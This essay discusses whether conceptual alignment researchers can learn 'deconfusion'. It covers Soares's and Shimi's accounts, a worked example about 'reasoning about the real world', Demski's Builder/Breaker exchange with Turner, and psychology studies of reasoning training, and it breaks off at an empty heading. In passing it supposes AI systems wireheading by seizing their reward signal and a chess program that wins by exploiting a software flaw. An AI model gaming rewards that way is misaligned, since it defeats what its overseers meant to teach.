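# Teaching deconfusion: how conceptual alignment researchers learn to turn vague worries into workable questions

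## What deconfusion is and what a trainee would have to learn

Deconfusion means making a muddled topic clear enough that people can reason about it and ask answerable questions. The word comes from research on AI alignment. *Deconfusion*, a page that collects writing on the subject on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it narrowly as a branch of alignment research and more broadly as the same activity in any field. People who supervise new alignment researchers would like to know whether they can teach it, which depends on what a trainee would have to learn.

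Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe AI alignment as the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce all the outcomes their creators want and no others. In much of this work, researchers train a model, measure what it does and revise their guesses, as in ordinary science. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes conceptual work, which includes clarifying what agency is, identifying threats and criticising proposals that nobody can test yet. Experiments and proofs cannot settle such work by the time somebody has to judge it, so people judge it by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging work this way pretty weak, which is a problem for mentors, who have no known answers to check a trainee's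 work against.

Alignment researchers need conceptual work because words they rely on, such as "optimization", can refer to more than one thing. Suppose an engineer wants a system to pursue a chosen goal. Training favours behaviour that scores well, but this does not settle what the finished system will pursue. Similarly, evolution selected genomes for leaving descendants, but it produced humans, who like ice cream and use birth control. "Optimization" here could mean evolution selecting for offspring or people pursuing things they enjoy. An argument that switches between the two meanings can seem sound and still reach a false conclusion. "Goal" and "agent" cause the same sort of trouble. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introductory essay, concludes that work done before anyone knows what these words mean is unreliable and may well not help. Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, finds even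 the concept of alignment research fairly confused.

Some researchers doubt that this kind of clarity is worth much. Rice and Manheim collected objections to one programme that aims at it, a line of mathematical research on idealised agents. Ngo had replied to the programme's defenders that machine learning safety research also clears up confusions, and that cognitive psychology might too. Rohin Shah had argued that a theory that stays imprecise is too far removed from a working system to help anyone align it. If anything, Ngo's point suggests that more researchers need the skill. Shah's is an objection to teaching it, since a mentee could become good at clarifying concepts and still produce nothing that an engineer can build on. According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. He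 assumes that the path to safe superintelligence will take a good deal more of it.

### Soares's definition

Nate Soares (2018), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, described deconfusion in an update on the institute's research. To deconfuse a topic, he wrote, is to become able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He said that if someone pressed him to explain what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused somewhere.

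He uses infinity as an example. At ten he wondered, for example, how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. He describes these thoughts as rearranged confusion, and says the same of what the best mathematicians of 1700 thought about infinity. By twenty, he was no longer confused in this way.

In Georg Cantor's theory of infinite collections, two collections have the same size when one can pair off their members with none left over. If eight new items are added in front of the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. So 8 plus infinity is infinity. Subtracting infinity from both sides then seems to prove that 8 equals 0, but subtracting infinity from infinity has no single result. Taking all the counting numbers away from the counting numbers leaves nothing,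 taking away only those above 8 leaves eight, and taking away the even ones leaves infinitely many. "Subtract infinity from both sides" never had a definite meaning, and once one sees that, the puzzle goes away without anyone having answered it.

Soares says that at twenty he was no match for Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700, but he had learned from the work other people had done. He concludes that "deconfusion can be transferred between people", and he also gives two examples from history. Michael Faraday could convey his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, but James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed its content in three lines. In 1998, conversations about AI risk went in circles, with people objecting that the economy was already superintelligent or that one could just unplug the machine. Twenty years later, Soares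 thought, a fourteen-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

All this seems right, but a mentor should be careful about what to conclude from it. Soares got a finished clarification from Cantor. Mastering Cantor's theory lets a student reason about infinity, but nobody would expect it to enable the student to come up with the next such theory. Likewise, learning to use Maxwell's equations doesn't give a physicist the ability that let Maxwell get them out of Faraday's notes. Someone training a deconfusion researcher has to teach them to produce clarifications that don't exist yet, and Soares's examples are no evidence that anyone can teach this. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), tsvibt tells newcomers bluntly, "You cannot read the understanding that you need."

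Learning concepts that others have clarified probably helps somewhat in learning to clarify new ones. Soares considers it an advantage that MIRI's researchers benefit from local traditions that grew up around earlier results, so he seems to think they pass on more than the results themselves. *A note about differential technological development* suggests that theoretical alignment work might, in the worst case, need a whole new generation of researchers raised on an unfinished version of the framework. But Soares also reports that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit in research taste from the people it hired, which reads more like selecting for an ability than teaching it.

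### Shimi's account

Soares defined the state that deconfusion aims for but said little about how to reach it. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, tried to describe the process in 2021. In his account, a person clears up a confusion by reducing the topic to better-understood ideas, with an application in mind.

"Application" here includes curiosity, as well as needing a concept for one part of an alignment proposal. For Shimi, the version of a concept worth having depends on the purpose. He wants the version of the intuition about "goal" that helps with the job at hand, rather than the essence of "goal", and a different job might require a different version.

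The reduction uses three kinds of tool. One, a handle, is a definition, formula or list of examples that defines a vague concept well enough for people to criticise and use it. Handles vary widely in precision. A story about how an AI system fails is a handle because it specifies at least some elements of a scenario, and so is a definition in terms of simpler ideas. The most precise kind is a formal definition that leaves exactly the right amount open, together with an argument that no other definition would work as well.

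Sometimes the ideas needed to build a handle are missing too. If this happens once or twice, a researcher can make handles for those ideas, but if it keeps happening, the researcher needs a language, a new stock of basic terms. Shimi distinguishes the two by whether the result serves the application as it stands (a handle) or first has to help deconfuse something else (a language). One of his examples is the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which gave researchers separate terms for the process that trains a system and for an optimizer that may arise inside the trained system. Having separate terms helps clear up the confusion in the case of evolution and ice cream.

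A translation links the confused topic to a field whose ideas are already clear. The link can be anything from a loose analogy to an exact mathematical correspondence. Shimi knew of no example from alignment.

He compares deconfusion to writing a computer function that one does not yet know how to write. Listing which outputs should go with which inputs corresponds to giving examples of a concept, and writing the function corresponds to making the handle. Reworking the surrounding code because it never supplies the information the function needs corresponds to building a language, and finding an existing library that already does the job corresponds to a translation.

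Shimi also distinguished deconfusion from fundamental research and conceptual engineering. Deconfusion is broader than fundamental research, since people working close to present-day AI systems also run into unclear concepts. He even credits a chef whose cooking class clarified for him what different techniques do to food. Conceptual engineering, the philosophical practice of designing concepts for a purpose, is close to making handles. But he saw no place in it for languages and translations, thought "engineering" an odd word for writing stories about failures, and did not want the associations that come with an existing literature.

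Distillation, which means explaining known results more clearly, is the related activity that matters most for teaching. Someone who hasn't studied a textbook that would answer all their questions is confused in an everyday sense, but Shimi does not expect deconfusion to help with that. A mathematician confused about infinity in 1700 had the kind of confusion Shimi means, because no book could have removed it. Soares had the same thoughts at age ten, but he mostly needed to be older and read Cantor. Whether clearing up a mentee's confusion will exercise the skill therefore depends on whether somebody has already resolved it, which the mentor cannot tell from the confusion alone. A mentor who assigns a topic with a well-known resolution may be teaching the mentee to study rather than to deconfuse.

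Shimi did not call his account a definition of deconfusion. He had planned to title it as a deconfusion of deconfusion, but dropped the idea after talking with Soares because, by the account's own standard, it needed to make doing deconfusion easier or better, and it had not done so yet.

### The parts of the skill

A mentor teaching deconfusion needs more specific goals than "become less confused". Practitioners' accounts of their own work suggest dividing it into six parts: noticing confusion, producing examples, trying different frames, proposing definitions, finding cases where they fail, and choosing a question.

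Noticing comes first because confusion rarely announces itself. Shimi describes a nagging feeling, and remarks that a crisp statement of the trouble would already be progress. He lists signs that a learner could watch for:

- saying one thing now and the opposite later;
- having so many different intuitions that no core emerges;
- shifting the meaning of a word from one thought to the next without noticing;
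- having intuitions about only a small corner of the cases the concept should cover;
- disagreeing with someone and never finding the point that would settle it;
- suspecting that the available words divide up the world wrongly.

A list of examples already gives a researcher a rough way to think about a concept, and varied examples help expose a definition that fits only some cases. In a comment on Shimi (2021), *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says that he does not expect to deconfuse a concept well with fewer than three uses for it, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He looks for uses that are as different as possible but still seem to involve the same phenomenon. He starts by taking them one at a time, because each use makes certain considerations stand out, and then examines those considerations in the other uses.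 This amounts to trying a frame, meaning a way of describing a situation that suggests which questions to ask and which details to ignore.

Proposing a definition and trying to break it are separate activities, as Shimi's experience illustrates. He says anyone can produce a formal definition with a bit of practice, but arguing that it captures the concept is hard. He once published a formal treatment of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is well explained by saying that it pursues a goal, without checking thoroughly enough that it fitted the idea. Wentworth had to point this out. Shimi was a trained theorist who could propose definitions, but he apparently failed to check this one properly because he was relieved to have something mathematical to study. tsvibt thinks newcomers generally break too few ideas, and tells them to do perhaps five or ten times as much proposing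 and breaking as they otherwise would.

A trainee also has to learn to choose which question to work on. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, suggests sketching a whole plan for avoiding catastrophe from AI, attacking it, and seeing which vague terms make the plan hard to judge. This gives a reason to work on one term rather than another. It is less clear whether people can learn good judgement about this from being told. John Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, thinks that working on the most important problems is probably the advice new researchers most need to follow, and expects that those not yet convinced of it will mostly have to learn it the hard way.

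This division into six parts is a convenience for teaching, based on the reports of a few experienced people, and a psychologist might divide the skill differently. But there is some reason to think that a person can be good at some parts and weak at others. Wentworth describes researchers who stay abstract and never make their ideas concrete enough to use, and others who rush to an ad hoc definition. Shimi warns people from mathematics and theoretical computer science against premature formalization, but tells those from philosophy and social science to build more mathematical models. If they are right, giving everybody the same exercise will harm some mentees, so a mentor has to find out which part is weak before choosing one. Someone who has improved at each part may still not combine them well on a real problem.

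### What "trainable" would have to mean

If a mentee spends three months with a mentor on the concept of optimization and comes out much clearer about it, we still have to assume three more things to conclude that deconfusion is a trainable skill.

To count as a success, the training must have caused the improvement. Motivated people read, argue with friends and get clearer over three months anyway, and a programme that selects its applicants carefully will have impressive graduates whatever it teaches them. Judging the training therefore requires some idea of how similar people do without it, which even a very experienced mentor's impressions don't provide. After about a decade of work on the hard problems of alignment and attempts to mentor a number of people in several settings, tsvibt describes his success at mentoring as unknown.

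The mentee also has to improve on topics they did not practise, which psychologists call transfer. Otherwise the mentor may only have handed over a clarified concept of optimization, as Cantor's successors handed Soares a clarified concept of infinity. A fair test would use a topic that neither the mentor nor the literature has already clarified for the mentee. That topic can be more or less distant from the practised one. Going from optimization to goal-directedness requires near transfer, while going to a muddle in economics requires far transfer. An alignment mentor might be content with near transfer, since the field has plenty of unclear concepts of its own.

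The improvement also has to last after the training ends. This is harder to achieve than in a subject like algebra, because a good mentor does part of the thinking while present. When the mentor asks for another example or spots a counterexample to a definition, the mentee's thinking looks better. Months later, the mentee has to think to do these things alone.

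## Turning a vague worry into a question one can work on

A mentee who has to work without a mentor's prompting needs a procedure to follow. No single author sets one out in full, but several practitioners describe parts of one, and the parts fit together in this order:

1. Write the worry down as a sentence.
2. Say what decision or research step depends on it.
3. List cases that clearly fit, cases that clearly don't, and unclear ones.
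4. Replace the suspect word with a description.
5. Propose a definition.
6. Attack the definition.
7. State the question that remains and what would answer it.

Mentees should expect to repeat steps 3 to 6. Shimi says researchers often build a crude handle, use it to find out where some of the confusion lies, and then build a better one. The evidence for the procedure is what experienced people say about their own work. None of them reports comparing mentees who followed such steps with mentees who didn't.

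### A worked example: "reasoning about the real world"

Nate Soares's 2018 update contains a good worry to practise on, because he took it through a few of these steps and then left it unresolved. He noticed that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reason only about something like a board. He thought this was part of why we needn't worry about them taking over the world, even if they ran on an implausibly large amount of computing power. So some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", but he could not say what that phrase meant.

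The worry, written as a sentence, is that some dangers from an AI system begin only when the system reasons about the real world. Writing it down helps because a change in a word's meaning is easier to notice on paper than in one's head. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), which asks readers to write out and criticise plans for avoiding catastrophe, similarly claims that several rounds of writing and criticism tend to reveal assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit.

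The second step comes from Shimi, who holds that one always deconfuses a concept for some application. He learned this partly from his own mistake. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, he admits that he wrote basically an entire post arguing that he could deconfuse goal-directedness without looking at applications. Three days later, he published *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong.

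Soares wanted to name one part of the alignment problem precisely. That purpose is so broad that it would be hard to tell whether a definition had served it. For a narrower purpose, suppose a company must decide which of its systems need a safety review before it runs them on a thousand times as much computing power. Soares doesn't discuss such a review, and the rest of the example mixes his cases with invented ones.

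For the third step, Shimi recommends lists of positive and negative examples as a way to work on a concept before any mathematics. Deep Blue and AlphaGo clearly don't fit. Ancient humans clearly do, and so does an AI agent that compares flights on the web and books one. Some cases are unclear. A weather-forecasting program has a detailed model of the actual atmosphere, but it doesn't do anything with the forecast. Another program might plan the roads, budget and policing of a large simulated town in a video game. The unclear cases are useful because two people who agree about Deep Blue may still disagree about the weather program. (How to get better at producing examples is a separate matter, with drills of its own.)

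The fourth step, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), is to stop using the disputed word. In his example, Albert claims that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry claims that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry that it doesn't generate auditory experiences, and these claims don't conflict. If they go on to argue about "acoustic vibrations", they can ban that too and say "pressure waves in a material medium", and if necessary they can ban "wave".

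The words to ban here are "reasoning", "real" and "world". Without them, one might say that Deep Blue works through sequences of legal moves and picks a move that leads to positions it scores highly. A hunter-gatherer expects the deer to run towards the river if he comes down from the ridge, and expects his cousin to be waiting by the river, so he climbs the ridge. The hunter's expectations cover many more kinds of thing than Deep Blue's, they are about deer and people rather than chess pieces, and he uses them to change what happens to the deer. "Reasoning about the real world" could refer to any of these differences.

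Soares proposes two definitions and argues against both. Under the first, a system reasons about the real world if the possibilities it considers literally include reality itself. He rejects this because ancient humans reasoned about the world without knowing that specific physical equations could describe it. The true description of the universe was not among the possibilities they considered, so the definition wrongly excludes them. It would also be a bad definition for the company, because it would exempt from review a system with all the abilities of an ancient human.

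Soares's second and last candidate is that the system builds internal models that are, in some sense, little representations of the whole of reality. But he can't say what counts as such a representation, or why a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits should count when a chessboard doesn't. Unlike the first definition, which gave a wrong answer, this one can't be applied to any case until somebody explains "representation", which is about as unclear as the phrase it was supposed to replace.

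A mentee could then try a third candidate: a system reasons about the real world if it chooses what to do partly by predicting what will happen to people or physical things. The hunter qualifies even if he thinks a spirit drives the deer, because he still predicts where the deer will go and acts on the prediction. Deep Blue doesn't qualify, and neither does the weather program, since it doesn't use its forecast to choose anything. So far this seems better than the first two.

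But suppose a chess program learns by playing millions of games against another program, which has a bug that makes it crash and forfeit the game after a certain odd sequence of moves. Training will favour that sequence. The chess program predicts nothing about computers or crashes, so the third definition exempts it, even though it now wins by interfering with a machine. A safety reviewer would surely want to know about this. The definition also exempts the town planner, because it predicts only what happens to simulated people, but it might plan a real town quite well with little further training.

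In this example, it seems better to stop patching the definition than to extend it to cover these cases and look for new counterexamples, because the attacks have separated several issues that the original phrase combined. The questions below, which are this text's and not Soares's, illustrate where a mentee might end up.

- If a program learns to win a game, how often does it come to win by exploiting flaws in the software around the game, despite having no model of that software? An experimenter could plant flaws of varying difficulty and count.
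- How much further training does a planner from one simulated town need before it can plan a very different one? An experimenter could measure this too, though going from a simulation to a real town might be harder than going between simulations.
- Could a system do serious harm if it had an accurate model of only a small part of the world, such as the people who supervise it? One convincing scenario would show that it could. Showing that it couldn't would take a general argument, which is much harder to come by.

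The company could use an answer to any of these questions, though none of them is about what "reasoning about the real world" means. Soares warns that even his own questions about representation are probably confused, and he might well think the same of these. He also says that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Abram Demski similarly estimates that clearly stating a problem is often 50% of the work.

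Sometimes no question remains at the last step. Suppose a driver passes a cliff and doesn't swerve. She feels she could have swerved, but if the universe is deterministic, it seems she couldn't have. One person might use "could" to mean that swerving was among the options she was able to consider and carry out, and another might use it to mean that the laws of physics left the outcome open. Once they have explained what they mean, they may find they have nothing left to disagree about. Yudkowsky calls this dissolving a question, and free will is his standard example. Not everyone who tries the exercise reaches his conclusion, and a mentor should allow that a question may have several good answers or none.

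The procedure can't be expected to remove all the confusion about a topic. *confusion isn't going away* criticises the idea that thinking approaches a final state in which people understand everything. A mentee can reasonably stop when the decision from the second step no longer depends on the vague word.

### Builder/Breaker

The attack in step 6 is hard to do alone, because people tend to go easy on definitions they have just come up with. In Builder/Breaker, someone else does the attacking. The method comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. The report describes its method as an imaginary dialogue in which a Builder makes proposals and a Breaker tries to break them. Demski, who adapted the method for deconfusion in 2022, says this is to an extent just how philosophers ordinarily work,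 but that seeing it written out clarified some things for him.

His Builder argues that some plan is safe. In a good argument, Builder states the assumptions, keeps them few and as plausible as possible, reasons soundly from them, and reaches a meaningful guarantee. Breaker can show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it fails. Breaker can also describe a case in which all the assumptions hold and things still go badly, which exposes a gap in the reasoning. Builder then has to fill the gap with a more detailed argument or another explicit assumption.

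Each role is mainly responsible for avoiding one of two kinds of error, which Demski describes as false positives and false negatives. He doesn't say which role avoids which, but presumably Breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and Builder against giving up on one that would work.

In the original report, any counterexample counts, however improbable, because the goal is a solution that works in the worst case. Demski also allows arguments about probabilities. Suppose Builder assumes that at least one of ten coin flips will come up heads, and Breaker objects that all ten could come up tails. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 with fair coins, which may be unacceptable if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, Breaker's objection is still logically correct, but Builder can dismiss it as too improbable. Breaker may also point out that an improbable counterexample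 suggests many others like it, which together are too probable to ignore.

Breaker points out what a plan fails to rule out, which people who don't know the method can mistake for a forecast. Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing what the rewards were for. Demski's point is that rewards can't rule this out, because any feedback people give fits both the lesson they meant to teach and the lesson "get good feedback". Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are confident such systems will wirehead, but Breaker would also challenge a plan that relied on wireheading, by asking what happens if the systems don't do it.

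Demski finds it more fruitful to treat this as a cooperative game than as a contest, since both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe and the roles only divide up the thinking. Breaker should therefore look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible, whereas someone playing to win might be happy with any flaw. Cooperation also affects how a mentee should take criticism. If Builder gives an informal sketch and Breaker has only fiddly technical objections, Demski considers this a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given a broader counterexample. Plans and objections start out informal and get more formal as the game goes on.

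This connects to deconfusion because certain terms keep coming up and getting in the way. Demski lists "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Once players have found the vague terms in their plan, they try to define them and check whether the definitions depend on other concepts that are just as unclear. A mentee without a worry to start from can find one this way.

The 2023 exercise turns this into a written task with a builder phase and then a breaker phase. In the builder phase, participants write a plausible story about how humanity might avoid extinction or disempowerment by AI. The story can involve politics as well as technology, and it needn't be detailed yet. Participants should set aside the thought that cleverer people disagree with them, since the goal is to develop their own views. The exercise began as a workshop, and discussing the ideas with other people is supposed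 to be an important part of it. Participants are told that after some time they will start to see patterns in the flaws, but it is unclear how many do.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the method encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they consider only a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions and lose touch with the actual problem.

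In Turner's example, a neural network has already learned a good deal by prediction and imitation when its trainers begin rewarding it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. Will it come to want diamonds or reward? Turner conjectures that at this stage the network doesn't model its own training in any detail. If the first few updates connect its motivation to its concept of a diamond, a motive to get reward may never develop. He accepts that this might be wrong, but he objects that people who play Builder/Breaker often conclude that simple reinforcement learning obviously won't work. He would rather they asked under what conditions a network comes to model the feedback process, and he thinks experiments on present-day networks could narrow this down substantially. Researchers would have to go by their current probabilities if they had to commit to a plan tomorrow, but they don't,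 so they can gather more information before they give up on an approach.

Demski replied that Builder is free to answer a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner had given. He compares the method to a tree search, in which one explores the promising branches first and goes back to the others when stuck. He suspected Turner had noticed that people using the method tend to treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments and forget to go back. If Breaker finds a testable assumption, Builder's next move can be to test it. Demski admitted that he is biased against evidence from such tests, because he doesn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's systems to highly capable future ones. He compared it to inferring what lies beyond the next hill by checking only this side.

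Turner accepted much of this. He wrote a short dialogue in which Builder defends the use of rewards and Breaker asks which learning algorithm Builder has in mind, and said the game seemed productive if it went like that. He hadn't distinguished the ideal method from the method as he believed people usually practise it, and he agreed that his criticism applied to the usual practice, which he remembered imperfectly. Demski suggested that the point might be that people can resolve some uncertainty by experiment rather than argument, and Turner said that was most of it.

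They still disagreed about the diamond. Demski thinks that a large enough network may contain a part that models the training process before training has even begun, so that training has to select against it. Turner expects training to favour other, simpler motivations, and says that Demski's argument would count against every possible way of scoring a network's outputs. Demski says that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out such parts would more or less solve the problem for him, but that nobody has made the simplicity argument work. Builder/Breaker did get them from a complaint about a method to a fairly specific claim about neural networks.

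Based on this exchange, a mentor could suggest a simple precaution. Each time a counterexample defeats a proposal, the mentee can write down the assumption that failed, roughly how probable the failure is, and whether any experiment would change that estimate. The mentee can then return to this list when the other approaches run out.

### How the procedure goes wrong

People with a mathematical background often make the mistake of going from step 1 straight to a formal version of step 5, and Shimi regularly feels tempted to do so himself. When a colleague finds a weak point in an informal argument that had seemed clear, and the argument fails, he misses his doctorate, when he could check whether he had solved a problem. So he goes back to his notebook and fills it with equations. He then risks ending up with a definition that doesn't fit the concept, like the definition of goal-directedness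 that Wentworth criticised.

In the "real world" example, a mentee might define how much a system reasons about the world as the number of separate quantities its internal model tracks. Deep Blue would get a low score, as it should, and the mentee could spend weeks proving things about how combining two systems affects the score. But a weather program tracks an enormous number of quantities, so it would probably score far above the hunter-gatherer. The mentee could have found this problem in a minute by checking the definition against the list of cases from step 3.

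A mentor can notice the problem from what the mentee talks about. If the mentee has spent the last three meetings on the properties of a formula without discussing a case, they have probably stopped checking. Shimi thinks that feeling certain about a formalization is itself a reason to suspect it. He suggests imagining that the formalization has turned out to be wrong and looking for where it fails, which works better for people who can act as if they really believed it was wrong. He did this with one of his formalizations of goal-directedness by looking for cases in which it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also suggests building several simple models that contradict each other, so that nobody can adopt one without further thought. He reports that Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on alignment, deliberately keeps his ideas vague until they take their final formal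 shape.

Mathematical taste can mislead people too. Shimi says that most good formal work of this kind uses quite basic mathematics. For example, Turner's work on why AI systems might seek power uses simple symmetry arguments, and Wentworth's work on abstraction uses causal diagrams and basic probability. He mentions one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory that uses much more advanced mathematics. He also prefers accuracy to elegance, and sees no point in proving a result for every kind of space when only one kind will come up. He worries that newcomers think they need to master a lot of mathematics before they can contribute.

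A mentor can still reasonably ask for a formal version of a concept, as long as the mentee treats it as a test of understanding. One reader argued to Shimi that people who believe they have deconfused a concept but can't formalize it should take this as a warning sign. Shimi agreed that anyone who has totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. But he thinks that many applications don't require total deconfusion, and that several valuable ideas in alignment, such as deception, haven't been completely formalized yet.

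Another way to go wrong is to settle a dispute about words that makes no other difference. Albert and Barry could agree that "sound" means acoustic vibrations and know no more about the forest than before. Yudkowsky's test is whether they expect to observe anything different. If they don't, they disagree only about how to use the word. They would disagree about more than the word if, for example, one expected the tree to have fallen to the left and the other to the right, or if they expected different things from a sound recorder left beside it.

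Some choices about words do matter, though, because somebody acts on them. In the example, whether the weather program "reasons about the real world" would be a purely verbal question if the company didn't use the answer to decide whether to review the program. A mentor can ask the mentee what they would do differently if the answer to their question went the other way. If the mentee has no reply after some thought, they have probably been working on a verbal dispute, or else they skipped step 2.

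Sharpening the wrong question is harder to spot, because the mentee has a clear question, knows what would answer it, and may even be making progress. But the answer wouldn't help with what they were worried about. Demski thinks this is a real risk for anyone who picks a topic from the field's list of established sub-problems, since no overall plan fits them all together. A commenter on his post adds that, as far as he can tell, nobody has managed to divide the alignment problem into even two parts that people can work on separately. Demski suggests spending at least a little time on the whole problem first. He points to two rough plans, by the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah. Both are extremely vague and depend on conditions nobody knows how to bring about, but they give some idea of how the parts would have to fit. He doesn't want people to drop a topic they are simply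 curious about.

Sometimes the word that seems most in need of a definition can stay vague. Demski gives the example of a quantilizer, a proposed kind of AI system that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a trusted source, such as a careful person, might have taken, rather than taking the best action it can find. Any given action is then at most a hundred times as likely as it would be if the person were acting. So if the person would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten thousand, whatever "catastrophe" means. The person's own rate still has to be low, and somebody has to know roughly what it is. But a mentee who had spent months defining "catastrophe" precisely would have worked on a question that doesn't affect this guarantee.

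## What studies of reasoning training lead one to expect

Psychologists have compared trained and untrained people on kinds of reasoning other than deconfusion, mostly statistical judgement and avoiding well-known errors. None of these studies was designed to train alignment researchers, but they give a mentor some idea of how much improvement to hope for.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants, of teaching meant to make students less prone to cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. Across 160 results pooled from 41 of these trials, trained students did better than the control groups by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better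 than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

Even this may be optimistic, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and some disappointing trials may have gone unpublished. Swaryandini and colleagues also leave open whether the students reason any better outside the classroom. The University of Queensland's press release about the research, *Change my mind* (2025), claims that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which overstates an effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

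A mentor could hardly notice an effect of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 230 trained people and 230 untrained people. If a mentor has taught eight people and is sure the training worked, either the mentor did much better than the average classroom or is seeing something other than the effect of the training.

But some individual studies found larger effects, and they differ in what they taught, how long they waited before testing and how closely the test resembled the lessons.

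### A rule with worked examples

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample tends to resemble the whole population more closely. In one test problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the left one is fair and the right one is fixed. Keith loses on the left, wins on the right, and concludes that the old man has it backwards. People who answer well point out that Keith has seen only a handful of plays.

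Their first experiment had 347 participants, adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs. Some read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, some read three everyday problems with worked answers, and some did both. The training took about 25 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. People with no training used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers. This rose to 56% with the sampling lesson alone, 54% with the worked problems alone and 64% with both. Among answers that used a statistical idea, the share that used it correctly rose from 54% without training to 71% with both kinds of training.

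Another group received only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief illustration. They used statistical ideas in 44% of their answers, hardly different from the group with no training. So the longer training must have done more than remind people of something they already knew how to use.

In a second experiment, with 166 students at the University of Michigan, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. One group saw the rule applied to obviously random events such as lotteries, another to measurable things such as athletic results, and a third to personal impressions such as whether one would like a college. All three groups did much better than untrained students (72 to 81% against 53%), and none did especially well on the kind of problem it had practised. The training seemed to transfer very well, but Fong and colleagues warn against assuming that this holds generally,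 because the students had only just learned the rule and the three kinds of problem were very broad.

Fong and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They picked 193 men at random from an introductory statistics course and telephoned half of them in the first week of the semester and half in the last. The interviewer claimed to be doing a survey of opinions about sports, and nobody suspected otherwise. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that a player wins the award after an exceptional year and his next year will probably be more ordinary, whereas a nonstatistical answer is that he has stopped trying so hard. At the start of the semester, 16% gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37% did. On a question about high batting averages early in the season, the figure rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference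 on two other questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

The increase from 16% to 37% is encouraging, since the students were at home and had no reason to think about their coursework. But most still didn't use the idea on the rookie question after a semester of statistics.

### Two years of graduate school

Longer training may do more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan and tested them again two years later. The test included questions about everyday statistics and about what counts as evidence for a cause. For example, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12% under his police chief, and the student has to choose the fact that would most damage this claim. (The best choice is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.)

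The fields served as comparison groups for one another, since all the students were two years older and had spent the time studying. The 24 psychology students improved a great deal on these questions, and the 87 medical students improved less but still clearly. The published test statistics imply that the average gain was about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual gains in psychology and about a third of a standard deviation in medicine. The 77 law students and 18 chemistry students showed no reliable improvement. A separate group of 129 medical students took the test twice, about six weeks apart, and did no better the second time, so practice at the test probably doesn't explain the gains.

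Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the social branches of psychology, first-years got 40.5% of the statistical and methodological questions right and third-years got 64.2%. Students in the more biological and experimental branches didn't improve, and neither did chemists. The social branches had only 17 first-years and 15 third-years. Students also chose their own fields, so those who chose social psychology may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. But it makes sense that people get better at reasoning about everyday causes if they spend two years doing research on everyday behaviour. Students in the other branches learned the same rules formally, but Lehman and colleagues believe they had much less practice applying them to ordinary life.

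Lehman and colleagues describe earlier research that bears on whether a logic course would help a confused mentee. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Few people give the correct answer, A and 7. Yet people easily see that to check whether every receipt over $20 has a signature on the back, they must turn over the large receipts and the unsigned ones. In this research, an entire course in logic didn't improve performance on problems of this kind, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. People already reason about permissions and obligations in daily life, and a lesson can build on that.

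### Debiasing games and forecasting lessons

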